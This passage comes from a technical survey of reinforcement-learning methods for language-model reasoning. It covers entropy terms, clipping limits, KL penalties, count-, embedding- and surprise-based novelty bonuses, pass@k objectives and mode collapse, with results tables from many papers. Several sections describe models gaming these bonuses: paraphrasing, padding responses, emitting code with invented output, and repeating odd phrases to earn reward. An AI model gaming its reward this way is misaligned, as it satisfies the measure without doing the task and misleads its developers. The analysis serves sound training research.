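The penalty halved the gain in mathematics but prevented nearly all of the loss in factual accuracy. A reward based only on mathematics would have been higher without the penalty. The experiment did not measure entropy, so it doesn't show whether the benefit came from preserving randomness or from keeping the model's earlier knowledge.

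Li and colleagues propose comparing the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference model:

$$D = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\alpha\,\pi_\theta(v) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats, even when the policy assigns high probability to a token that is very unlikely under the reference. This reportedly recovers the starting model's calibration and matches the mathematics performance of training without a penalty.

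### Do these methods add a second objective?

Zhang and colleagues write that their reweighting preserves the original reward objective, which is true in a limited sense. Reweighting has no effect on prompts that the model always answers correctly, while an entropy term still affects them. Neither reweighting nor clipping can make a wrong response score higher than a correct one.

However, many policies usually earn the same maximum correctness reward. Suppose the model chooses between two methods that always work, one with probability 90% and the other with 1%, and the remaining choices fail. Any split between the two working methods gives perfect accuracy, so the reward does not determine the final split. With a clipping limit of either 1.20 or 1.28, the common method can take all the remaining probability within one batch. The rare method can reach at most 6% after ten batches under the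 lower limit, or 12% under the higher one. Once the model stops choosing methods that fail, the correctness reward no longer provides a training signal, and the model keeps whatever split it has reached.

Discarding responses also changes which problems the model learns from most. With a pass rate of $p$, the advantage of a correct response is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and that of a wrong one is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a single update with many samples, these are also the relative sizes of the push toward a higher pass rate from each kind of response:

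| Pass rate | Push from correct responses | Push from wrong responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

GRPO pushes equally hard on the easy prompt and the hard one. A method that drops the correct responses pushes four times as hard on the easy prompt. Entrocraft's formula also averages over the responses it keeps, which raises the ratio to 16. Using Entrocraft to encourage exploration could therefore shift training toward problems the model already solves.

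Jin and colleagues' runs show that such choices can affect other tasks. All five runs below used the same mathematics problems for training, the same reward and four updates per batch. The last run gradually changed the weights of positive and negative advantages.

| Run | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Instruction following (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% | 29.8% |
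| Upper limit of 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5.9% | 31.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 7.9% | 31.1% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 7.6% | 30.8% |
| Advantage reweighting | 0.330 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 33.1% |

Mathematics scores differed by at most 1.5 points, but programming accuracy fell by more than a third in every modified run. The modified models may still have kept their ability to program. Given 64 attempts, the Clip-Cov model solved 34.6% of the programming problems, the same as the GRPO model, so it mainly succeeded less often on each attempt. Sampling at a temperature of 1 probably contributed to the lower accuracy.

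These side effects are positive in some setups and negative in others. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Cov raised LiveCodeBench accuracy from 15.8% to 19.8% but lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 37.2% to 27.4%.

Some of these methods also have an explicit second goal. KL-Cov adds a penalty to the loss, and Entrocraft steers entropy toward a range the developer chooses. Even without such a penalty or target, a changed update rule can favor some correct behaviors over others, so developers should test it as carefully as an entropy bonus.

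### What developers report using

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 control entropy in different ways. ByteDance's open system used the higher clipping limit and no KL penalty. Skywork used an entropy term with an adaptive coefficient. DeepSeek used a small KL penalty for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and a very loose clipping limit for the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1.

MiniMax used CISPO without a KL penalty for its M1 model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the same method for models that act over many steps. It sets a lower bound of zero on the probability ratio, which is equivalent to M1's lack of a lower bound because the ratio is never negative. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison from outside MiniMax, by Khatri and colleagues, in which CISPO had the highest projected final performance among recent algorithms.

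These reports leave out details that a developer would need to reproduce the results, so knowing a recipe's name isn't enough to predict how a run will behave. MiniMax says it tuned only CISPO's upper limit for M1, but doesn't give the value. *DAPO* reports that plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model, and suggests that DeepSeek's paper omitted important training details.

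During training, some responses from MiniMax's M1 also fell into long repetitive loops in which each token became almost certain. Average entropy can hide this problem. The training system stopped a response after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99.

### Choosing between an entropy term and a changed update rule

With only one update per batch, a higher clipping limit, CISPO, CE-GPPO and KL-Cov have essentially no effect, because the policy being updated is still the one that sampled the batch. Clip-Cov, advantage reweighting, Entrocraft and an entropy term still work.

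When training uses several updates per batch and reducing that number would make it too slow, raising the upper clipping limit is a reasonable first change. It requires one new setting and does not affect prompts whose responses all receive the same reward. If entropy then keeps rising, the developer can lower the limit or switch to a method that responds to measured entropy. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level their methods maintained and final accuracy, so there is little reason to aim for the highest stable level.

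Once the policy is nearly deterministic, an entropy term is more useful than a changed update rule. A changed rule works only when rewards differ within a group, and it can reinforce only alternatives that the policy samples. An entropy term also affects tokens that never appear in a rollout, so it needs an entropy target and must be restricted to plausible tokens.

In the available comparisons, changed update rules do better than a fixed entropy coefficient, but not clearly better than an adaptive one. In the Entrocraft experiments with GRPO, a fixed entropy term averaged 47.0%, the higher clipping limit 47.4% and Clip-Cov 48.2%. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the adaptive term with the higher target scored 45.4% in mathematics, slightly above Clip-Cov. Clip-Cov had the higher pass@64, however (75.8% versus 73.8%).

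If the model must also remain reliable on factual questions, a small KL penalty may be worth using even though it lowers task accuracy. The developer can train with and without the penalty, then compare factual accuracy, calibration, and task score.

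## Rewarding novel or diverse responses

A developer can reward complete responses that differ from earlier ones (a novelty bonus) or from the others in their group (a diversity bonus), instead of rewarding uncertainty at each token. With either bonus, the developer has to choose which feature of the responses to compare, and the policy learns to vary that feature.

Suppose a model samples four responses when asked to add up the integers from 1 to 100. The first pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and gets 5,050. The second does the same in different words. The third makes the same pairs but gets the final multiplication wrong and answers 5,000. The fourth proves a general formula and also gets 5,050. A bonus for unusual final answers favors the third response, which is wrong, and a bonus for unusual wording can favor the second as much as the fourth. Only the fourth uses a new method,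 but none of the bonuses below measures methods directly.

### Final answers

Final answers are the easiest feature to compare, because the verifier already extracts them. There are also few of them. In Song and colleagues' experiments, base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many samples. Their bonus depends on $N(x,a)$, the number of times training has sampled answer $a$ to question $x$:

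$$b = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

The bonus is 1 for a new answer, 0.5 after four visits and 0.1 after a hundred. Song and colleagues multiply it by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model, and add it to the response's advantage.

This formula comes from upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, which add a bonus to options whose average reward is still uncertain. But a verifier always grades the same answer the same way, so one visit is enough to establish that an answer is wrong. The bonus still rewards further visits to that answer. In the experiments, it helped models solve more of their training questions but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt generalization.

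They therefore tried subtracting a baseline from the bonus, so that common answers receive a penalty. One version subtracts the average bonus of the other responses in the group, and another subtracts a constant, $b_0$. With $b_0 = 0.5$, the signal is positive for answers with fewer than four visits and negative for those with more than four. With $b_0 = 1$, the value they used for the easier training problems, the signal is never positive, so it only penalizes repetition. Both versions switch off when every response in a group is correct, because they would otherwise penalize the right answer for being common.

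Song and colleagues note that subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged. Any improvement over the plain bonus must come from something else, such as the noise in small groups or the exception for groups that are entirely correct.

A model could earn the bonus by reasoning as before and writing a different number at the end. To prevent this, Song and colleagues leave the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so the gradient changes only the reasoning. The answer checker also treats mathematically equivalent answers as the same, so writing 0.5 instead of 1/2 earns no bonus. A mistake in the reasoning can still earn the bonus by producing a new answer, while a new method that leads to a familiar answer doesn't. The bonus is poorly suited to multiple-choice questions, where the model soon tries every option and all but one are wrong.

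Song and colleagues also analyze a simplified problem with many possible reasoning traces and few possible answers. The reward lost while searching can grow with the number of traces if learning about one trace reveals nothing about the others. If the model can use one trace to identify all others that lead to the same answer, the loss over $T$ attempts grows only as $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, where $m$ is the number of answers. Counting answers therefore helps only to the extent that the model generalizes between traces with the same answer.

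### Earlier responses or the current group

Song and colleagues distinguish historical exploration, which compares a response with everything sampled earlier in training, from batch exploration, which compares it only with the current group. Historical exploration leads training toward answers the model has not tried, while batch exploration keeps the trained model's attempts varied when someone samples several.

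Their batch version penalizes each response in a group of $n$ for sharing its answer with others:

$$b_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

In a group of eight responses where five give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, the penalties are 0.5, 0.125 and 0, respectively. Rewarding unique answers instead of penalizing repeated ones brought no meaningful improvement.

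A model can achieve either kind of exploration without the other. It can earn a high historical bonus with eight copies of the same rare answer, or avoid the batch penalty by giving the same set of eight distinct answers in every epoch.

The table averages test results over the four combinations of Song and colleagues' two models (Llama and Qwen) and two problem sets, each with three random seeds:

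| Method | Pass@1, final checkpoint | Pass@32, final checkpoint | Pass@1, best checkpoint | Pass@32, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.8% | 48.3% | 30.9% | 55.0% |
| Plain count bonus | 30.1% | 49.4% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Count bonus, group baseline | 31.2% | 49.4% | 31.4% | 54.7% |
| Count bonus, constant baseline | 32.0% | 49.4% | 32.5% | 55.0% |
| Batch penalty | 31.5% | 51.0% | 31.8% | 54.9% |

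At the end of training, the constant baseline had the best single-attempt accuracy and the batch penalty had the best pass@32. At the best checkpoints, however, pass@32 was almost the same for every method, including plain GRPO. The bonuses mainly reduced a late decline in pass@32, which a developer could also avoid by stopping training earlier. A smaller late decline does not explain the constant baseline's gain in single-attempt accuracy, because that gain also appears at the best checkpoints.

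The batch penalty made groups more varied on unsolved questions, where variety was most useful. On these questions, the Qwen model gave 5.4 different answers per group of eight, compared with 4.8 under GRPO and 4.9 under the constant baseline. On solved questions, it gave about 2.3 under all three.

More exploration during training did not always improve results on new problems. Song and colleagues collected 996 questions that the Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. When trained on these questions, the model solved more of them with either kind of bonus than with GRPO, but no method meaningfully improved its test results.

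### Learned visit counts

Long solutions almost never repeat word for word, so counting them requires grouping similar ones. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. They sorted the embeddings into cells and counted the responses in each. Most responses fell into the same cell or neighboring ones, so the counts did not distinguish different lines of reasoning.

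Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, trained a network to estimate the counts instead. Their method, MERCI, treats the text up to each token as a state. At every visit to a state, it draws 20 random values, each either −1 or 1, and trains the network to predict them. Random values are unpredictable, so the network's best output is their average over all visits. After one visit, each average is −1 or 1 and its square is 1. After $n$ visits, the square is $1/n$ on average. With $d = 20$ values per visit,

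$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert f(s)\rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{N(s)}$$

where $f(s)$ is the network's output for state $s$. Because the network generalizes, it also gives low values to new texts that resemble familiar ones. MERCI combines the estimates for a response of length $l$ into

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{1}{d}\lVert f(s_i)\rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is a selected set of tokens. It then compares $B$ with the group's average and adds only positive differences to the advantage, up to a cap.

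The selection was essential because tokens with high values included not only new lines of reasoning but also Python code and its supposed output, although the model could not run code. MERCI keeps the top 30% of tokens, requires them to be in continuous stretches, and removes code blocks, meaningless repetition and rare characters. Without this last filter, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 38.9%, compared with 40.5% for plain GRPO and 42.2% for the complete method. The filter blocks only the exploits that Zhang and colleagues anticipated.

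MERCI improved average accuracy on all six benchmarks. Average pass@k also rose, from 65.2% to 67.4%, but this gain is less convincing because it comes entirely from solving four more AIME questions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a Llama model to write database queries. On Spider, a benchmark not used in training, the original model's pass@16 was 94.6%. GRPO reduced it to 82.9%, and adding MERCI raised it only to 85.6%. MERCI also raised accuracy with one answer per question from 74.7% under GRPO to 78.0%.

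### Hidden states

A language model's hidden states, the internal values it computes for each token, offer another way to compare responses. Tuyls and colleagues average the last layer's hidden states over a response and compress the result to 512 numbers, giving a vector $h_i$. For a group of $k$ responses, they compute

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j h_j^\top, \qquad b_i = h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i$$

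The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the group's responses cover each direction, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The resulting score, called an elliptical bonus, is high for a response whose direction few others share.

For example, suppose three responses have the vector $(1,0)$ and one has the vector $(0,1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, $\Sigma$ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The three similar responses each score 1/4, and the other scores 1/2. Tuyls and colleagues multiply the score by a coefficient and add it to the task reward. They start a new $\Sigma$ for every batch, so the bonus measures diversity within the group rather than novelty over training.

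When $\lambda$ is very small, the bonus also barely distinguishes similar responses from different ones, because in a space of 512 dimensions, eight responses that differ even slightly each have their own direction. If two vectors of length 1 are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.9, each scores 0.37 at $\lambda = 1$, while a vector orthogonal to the others scores 0.50. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the scores are 0.995 and 0.999.

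Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus. On AIME 2024, the resulting model solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained with plain GRPO solved with 256. The bonus also prevented the usual drop in pass@k below the base model's at large $k$. The new model's responses were less probable under the base model than the GRPO model's responses were, which Tuyls and colleagues interpret as evidence of new behavior. Incoherent text would also be less probable, so the improvement in pass@k is better evidence that some of the variety was useful.

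Hidden states reflect style, language and topic as well as reasoning, so a response can move in a new direction by changing its format or drifting off topic. Because the bonus uses an average over all tokens, a long digression can affect it more than one decisive step does.

### Prediction error against a random network

Random network distillation measures novelty with two networks. One, $f$, has random weights that never change. The other, $g$, learns to reproduce the output of $f$ on the inputs that training encounters. The bonus is the remaining error:

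$$b(x) = \lVert g(x) - f(x)\rVert^2$$

The output of $f$ serves only as a target for $g$ to learn. The error of $g$ is smaller on inputs similar to those it was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar input.

In video games, the method takes an image of the screen as input, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to language model reasoning in 2025. Dai and colleagues object that this requires an extra network and depends on a good numerical representation of long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues add that there is no theory of how quickly such a bonus should shrink. In contrast, MERCI's estimate has a known target of $1/n$.

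Strange wording and unusual characters are also unfamiliar inputs, so they can produce a large error even when the response contains no new reasoning. The error shrinks as $g$ learns them, but the policy can then switch to another kind of unusual text.

### The model's own surprise

The policy's own probabilities provide a simpler measure of novelty. Dai and colleagues reward a response of $T$ tokens for its average surprise:

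$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

A response's surprise, measured as its average negative log-probability per token, is the logarithm of its perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Averaged over many samples, surprise is roughly the policy's token entropy, so adding it to every response's reward would have much the same effect as an entropy term. Unlike the entropy at a given position, however, surprise depends on which token the policy samples, so a bonus for it can give an unusual correct response more reward than a predictable one. Among wrong responses, the bonus leaves the confident ones with the largest penalty.

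A model can easily increase a bonus for average surprise (negative log probability per token) by changing its wording but not its argument. In a 200-token response whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.9, average surprise is 0.11 nats. Replacing ten words with synonyms that have a probability of 0.01 raises it to 0.33. Dai and colleagues limit the bonus to a fraction of the task reward for this reason.

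With Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. These gains required removing the bonus partway through training. When the bonus had a constant weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus.

Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for disagreement within PPO's second network, the critic. They gave it several output heads, trained each on a different random part of the data, and used the standard deviation of their predictions of success:

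$$B_t = \mathrm{std}\big(\hat V_1(q, o_{\le t}),\dots,\hat V_K(q, o_{\le t})\big)$$

The heads should agree on familiar kinds of text and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement did fall during training and was lower on the training problems than on two other datasets. Dai and colleagues prove that disagreement approximates a count-based bonus in a simplified linear setting. Average accuracy was 46.5% with ordinary PPO, 46.6% with two heads, 48.5% with four, 48.1% with eight and 48.6% with 16.

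Disagreement depends on how hard success is to predict, so a confused or ambiguous partial solution can earn the bonus just as a promising new one can. Swapping in synonyms may raise a disagreement bonus less than a perplexity bonus, because a good critic would give two wordings of the same step similar values. Dai and colleagues did not test this.

### Surprise under a frozen reference model

Surprise can also come from a model that does not change during training. The basic quantity is the same average as before, with the reference model's probabilities in place of the policy's:

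$$B_{\text{ref}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, use a variant of this as a bonus for correct responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on difficult mathematics. On the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 was:

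| Model | Pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After training on worked solutions | 23% |
| After reinforcement learning without the bonus | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 36% |

The bonus made little difference with a single attempt. The seven-point gain at 32 attempts is only seven problems, but an analysis of the reasoning suggests that the bonus changed more than the wording. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each part of a solution by its function. Without the bonus, reinforcement learning reduced tentative hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution and abandoned approaches from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, both stayed closer to their earlier levels.

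A frozen reference model keeps the target fixed as the policy changes, but it does not account for what the policy has already produced. If the policy learns to open every solution with the same odd phrase, the phrase soon becomes likely under the policy but remains improbable under the reference model. The policy can therefore earn this bonus indefinitely by repeating the phrase. The bonus also counteracts a KL penalty to the same reference model.

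### Wording, formulas and embeddings

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compare the written responses themselves. Their method, DIVER, has two versions. Textual diversity uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many word sequences two texts share:

$$\mathrm{TD}_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\mathrm{BLEU}(o_i,o_j)\big)$$

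Equational diversity is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response in the group:

$$\mathrm{ED}_i = \frac{|F_i \setminus F_{-i}|}{|F_i|}$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of formulas in response $i$, and $F_{-i}$ is the set of formulas in the other responses. A response with six formulas, three of them unique, scores 0.5.

Paraphrasing directly raises textual diversity. Equational diversity is harder to raise by rewording, but irrelevant formulas count as much as useful ones. Adding two irrelevant formulas to the response with six raises its score to 5/8, or 0.63. In practice, the easiest way to exploit the bonuses was to write longer responses. When Hu and colleagues also gave the textual or equational bonus to wrong responses, the model wrote much longer responses, which increased the bonus, and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not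 restore accuracy, so DIVER gives the bonus only to correct responses.

All the runs below started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the comparison run used GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. Training used only mathematics problems.

| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three benchmarks on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Higher clipping limit | 40.7% | 55.2% |
| Textual diversity | 42.3% | 58.4% |
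| Equational diversity | 43.0% | 56.5% |
| Both | 43.1% | 58.8% |

The formula bonus did slightly better in mathematics, and the text bonus did better elsewhere. Combining them gave the best results on both averages, though by small margins.

Embeddings can recognize that two differently worded passages have similar content. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, pay a correct response for its distance from the most similar response in a comparison set:

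$$b = 1 - \max_{z'}\cos(z, z')$$

Here $z$ is the response's embedding, and $z'$ ranges over the embeddings of the other responses in the group and of up to six recent correct responses to the same prompt. The bonus therefore rewards both diversity within the group and novelty relative to recent training.

Comparing each response with its nearest neighbor, instead of averaging over the group, changes what the model has to do to earn the bonus. Suppose a group of eight contains two solutions with no shared wording, each repeated word for word four times. Every response then has a textual diversity of 4/7, or 0.57, because it differs from four of the other seven, but its nearest-response bonus is zero because the group contains exact copies of it. The nearest-response bonus therefore suits a developer who wants eight separate solutions, while an average is enough to maintain two approaches.

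With the ExTra bonus alone, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks with one attempt and 70.6% with 16, compared with 47.1% and 66.4% for GRPO. The embeddings came from a small general-purpose model and may reflect vocabulary, topic or layout instead of the logic of a proof. A correct solution with an unnecessary detour could therefore earn a higher reward than a clear one.

DARLING, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, instead trains a classifier to divide responses into groups and raises the advantage of those classified as more diverse, according to Hu and colleagues' DIVER paper. The classifier can group paraphrases together if its training examples do, but the policy can exploit any superficial difference that the classifier misclassifies as a new idea.

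### Testing the bonuses against each other

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the models, problems and baselines differ. The ExTra paper directly compares three novelty signals. All four runs also used the paper's second technique, which restarts failed problems from a promising partial solution.

| Novelty signal | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| The policy's own surprise | 49.4% | 67.9% |
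| New four-word sequences | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| Embedding distance | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Rewarding embedding distance was only slightly better than rewarding new word sequences with one attempt, but five points better with 16. This would be expected if the word-sequence bonus mostly produced paraphrases, which do not help when the original approach fails. The embedding bonus also added more time to each training step, about 200 seconds compared with 37 for the word-sequence bonus.

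The comparison may favor embeddings, because the strength of the bonus mattered as much as the choice of signal. With half the coefficient, the embedding bonus scored 48.2% and 68.2%, no better than word sequences. With five times the coefficient, it scored 41.6% and 60.9%, worse than no bonus. The three signals have different ranges, so a fair test would require tuning the coefficient for each one.

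Tuyls and colleagues compared their hidden-state bonus with a method that gives more reward to correct responses that are improbable under the current policy. On AIME 2024, the hidden-state bonus was slightly behind until 64 attempts and ahead with more attempts. On two easier benchmarks, it did about as well or better from two attempts onward.

They also describe a way to test a measure of diversity without training a model. The developer samples a large pool of responses from the unchanged model, uses the measure to pick a varied subset, and checks whether the subset contains a correct response more often than a random subset of the same size. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, selecting responses by their hidden states improved the average number of responses needed to find a correct one by more than 50% on four benchmarks.

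Weak models gained nothing from this selection or did worse with it. It also didn't help when the pool was sampled at a high temperature. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that high temperatures produced incoherent responses whose hidden states looked novel. A bonus based on the same measure could reward such responses during training, so the test is worth repeating at several temperatures before a developer uses the bonus.

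## Rewarding a set of attempts instead of each attempt

A novelty or diversity bonus requires the developer to decide which differences between responses count. Training for pass@k avoids that decision by rewarding a set of $k$ attempts if at least one is correct, so a second correct attempt adds no reward. With graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests a program passes, the corresponding objective is the highest reward in the set, called max@k.

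### The weight of a correct attempt

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Differentiating pass@k gives

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

where $\nabla p$ is the gradient for ordinary accuracy. The factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, which is the only case in which a correct attempt changes the result. The factor $k$ appears because any of the attempts could be the one that succeeds.

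When $k = 4$ and the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, the other three attempts all fail with probability 0.729, so the weight is 2.916. On a prompt it solves 90% of the time, they all fail with probability 0.001, so the weight is 0.004. Pass@4 training therefore gives a small gain in accuracy on the hard prompt 729 times the weight of the same gain on the easy one.

Some versions are much milder. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, divide by the standard deviation of the set's reward, much as GRPO does for single rewards. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, work out which objective each such method maximizes when groups are large. Their formulas give these weights on $\nabla p$:

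| Method | Prompt solved 10% of the time | Prompt solved 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Pass@4 | 2.916 | 0.004 |
| Pass@4 with division by the standard deviation | 1.53 | 0.10 |

The division reduces the ratio between the two prompts from 729 to about 15.

None of these weights depends on how a correct response was reached, so a new proof gets no more weight than a copy of an old one. As Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, the pass@k gradient for a single prompt is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a number.

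Variety comes from trade-offs between prompts. In the earlier example from Liu, one strategy solves 70% of questions and another solves the other 30%. A policy that must use the same mixture for every question maximizes pass@1 by always choosing the first strategy, which gives 70% with any number of attempts. To maximize pass@4, it should choose the first strategy 57% of the time. This raises pass@4 to 94% but lowers pass@1 to 53%.

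### Turning the objective into advantages

Training usually samples more than $k$ rollouts per prompt, so it can average over every possible set of $k$. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives each rollout credit for how much it improves, on average, on the best of $k-1$ others. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and $k = 4$. For a correct rollout, 20 of the 35 possible sets of three others contain no correct answer, so its credit is 20/35, or 0.57. A wrong rollout never improves on the others, so its credit is zero.

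These credits estimate the gradient correctly on average, but they are never negative, which adds noise. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) presents MaxPO, which compares the average result of sets that contain a rollout with that of equally large sets that leave it out. In the same group, MaxPO gives correct rollouts +0.43 and wrong ones −0.14. The gap is still 0.57, but the eight advantages now add up to zero. If five or more of the eight rollouts were correct, every advantage would be zero, because any set of four would contain a correct answer.

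Takashiro and colleagues also show that several methods with different derivations produce the same advantages up to a scaling factor. The method by Chen, Qin and colleagues is one of them.

### Results of pass@k training

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with 16 rollouts per prompt and compared ordinary training, pass@8 training and an entropy term. For the entropy term, they tried several coefficients and reported the best. The coding test was HumanEval, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract grid puzzles, of which they used an easy subset. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16:

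| Model and test | Ordinary training | Entropy term | Pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2% / 42.6% | 20.9% / 44.0% | 20.7% / 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2% / 56.8% | 48.5% / 58.2% | 48.6% / 61.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7% / 61.0% | 35.9% / 65.3% | 35.8% / 71.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, coding | 67.4% / 72.8% | 63.9% / 74.3% | 63.6% / 79.3% |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% / 8.2% | 4.0% / 8.9% | 26.7% / 44.5% |
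| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% / 8.0% | 8.0% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 43.1% |

On mathematics and coding, pass@8 training lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.8 points with one attempt and raised them by 5 to 11 with sixteen. The entropy term lowered single-attempt scores by about as much and raised sixteen-attempt scores by less. On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled, and Gemma2-9B solved only 12% of its training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% under pass@8 training. Pass@8 training gives far more weight to rare successes, which matter most on such a set.

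A larger $k$ can give worse results. An earlier method with $k$ equal to the number of rollouts had only one set to learn from, and its noisier gradient led to lower scores than pass@8 training on every test. Walder and Karkhanis also trained for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 afterwards. This raised pass@k at every $k$ above 1 without lowering pass@1.

Chen, Qin and colleagues report that pass@k training improved pass@k while maintaining pass@1, and that further training could turn the gain into higher pass@1. Their milder weighting of hard prompts may partly explain why pass@1 did not fall, though their models and tasks were also different.

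Takashiro and colleagues trained with $k = 2$ and tested on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with Walder and Karkhanis's estimator, MaxPO improved average pass@256 by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At the end of training, estimated gradient noise was 77% lower for the Llama model. GRPO remained competitive when the test allowed only a few attempts.

A related option is to optimize an objective between the average reward and the maximum, as in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025).

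### Why single-attempt accuracy can fall

For each prompt, pass@1 and pass@k agree on the direction of improvement, so the loss in pass@1 must come from combining prompts. Barakat and colleagues attribute it to interference. All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps one prompt can hurt another.

Suppose an update raises success on a hard prompt from 10% to 11% and lowers it on an easy prompt from 90% to 88%. Average pass@1 falls by 0.5 percentage points, but average pass@4 rises by 1.4 because the easy prompt still almost always gets a correct answer in four attempts. Barakat and colleagues prove that a pass@k update can lower pass@1 this way when the prompts it favors conflict with the rest, and they illustrate the effect in mathematics and coding.

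A developer can check for interference by tracking accuracy separately on prompts that were easy before training, because a drop in accuracy on them barely changes the pass@k objective.

### Collapse as an optimum

Under pass@k training, as under pass@1, a policy that always gives the same correct response gets a perfect score, so one cause of collapse remains. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already argued that the standard reinforcement learning objective is flawed for language models because it leads to this kind of collapse.

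Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) use linear programming in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* to show that, without an entropy term, putting all the probability on one correct response is optimal. They state that every optimal policy has this form. This is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses is just as accurate, as in the earlier example of two methods that always work.

The path that training takes can then favor collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the averaged policy-gradient update to whole answers instead of tokens. For two answers with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and advantages $A_i$ and $A_j$,

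$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_iA_i - p_jA_j$$

If both are correct, their advantages are equal, so the more common answer gains faster. Suppose two correct answers start at 20% and 10%, and a wrong answer has the remaining 70%. The equation then gives:

| Accuracy | More common correct answer | Less common correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 75% | 15% |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% |

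This happens without any lack of exploration, because the calculation uses exact gradients and the policy gives both answers some probability from the start. With equal rewards, the divergence is slower than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues describe, because the advantages of correct answers approach zero as wrong answers disappear.

A KL penalty changes the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution for reward $R$ and penalty coefficient $\beta$:

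$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

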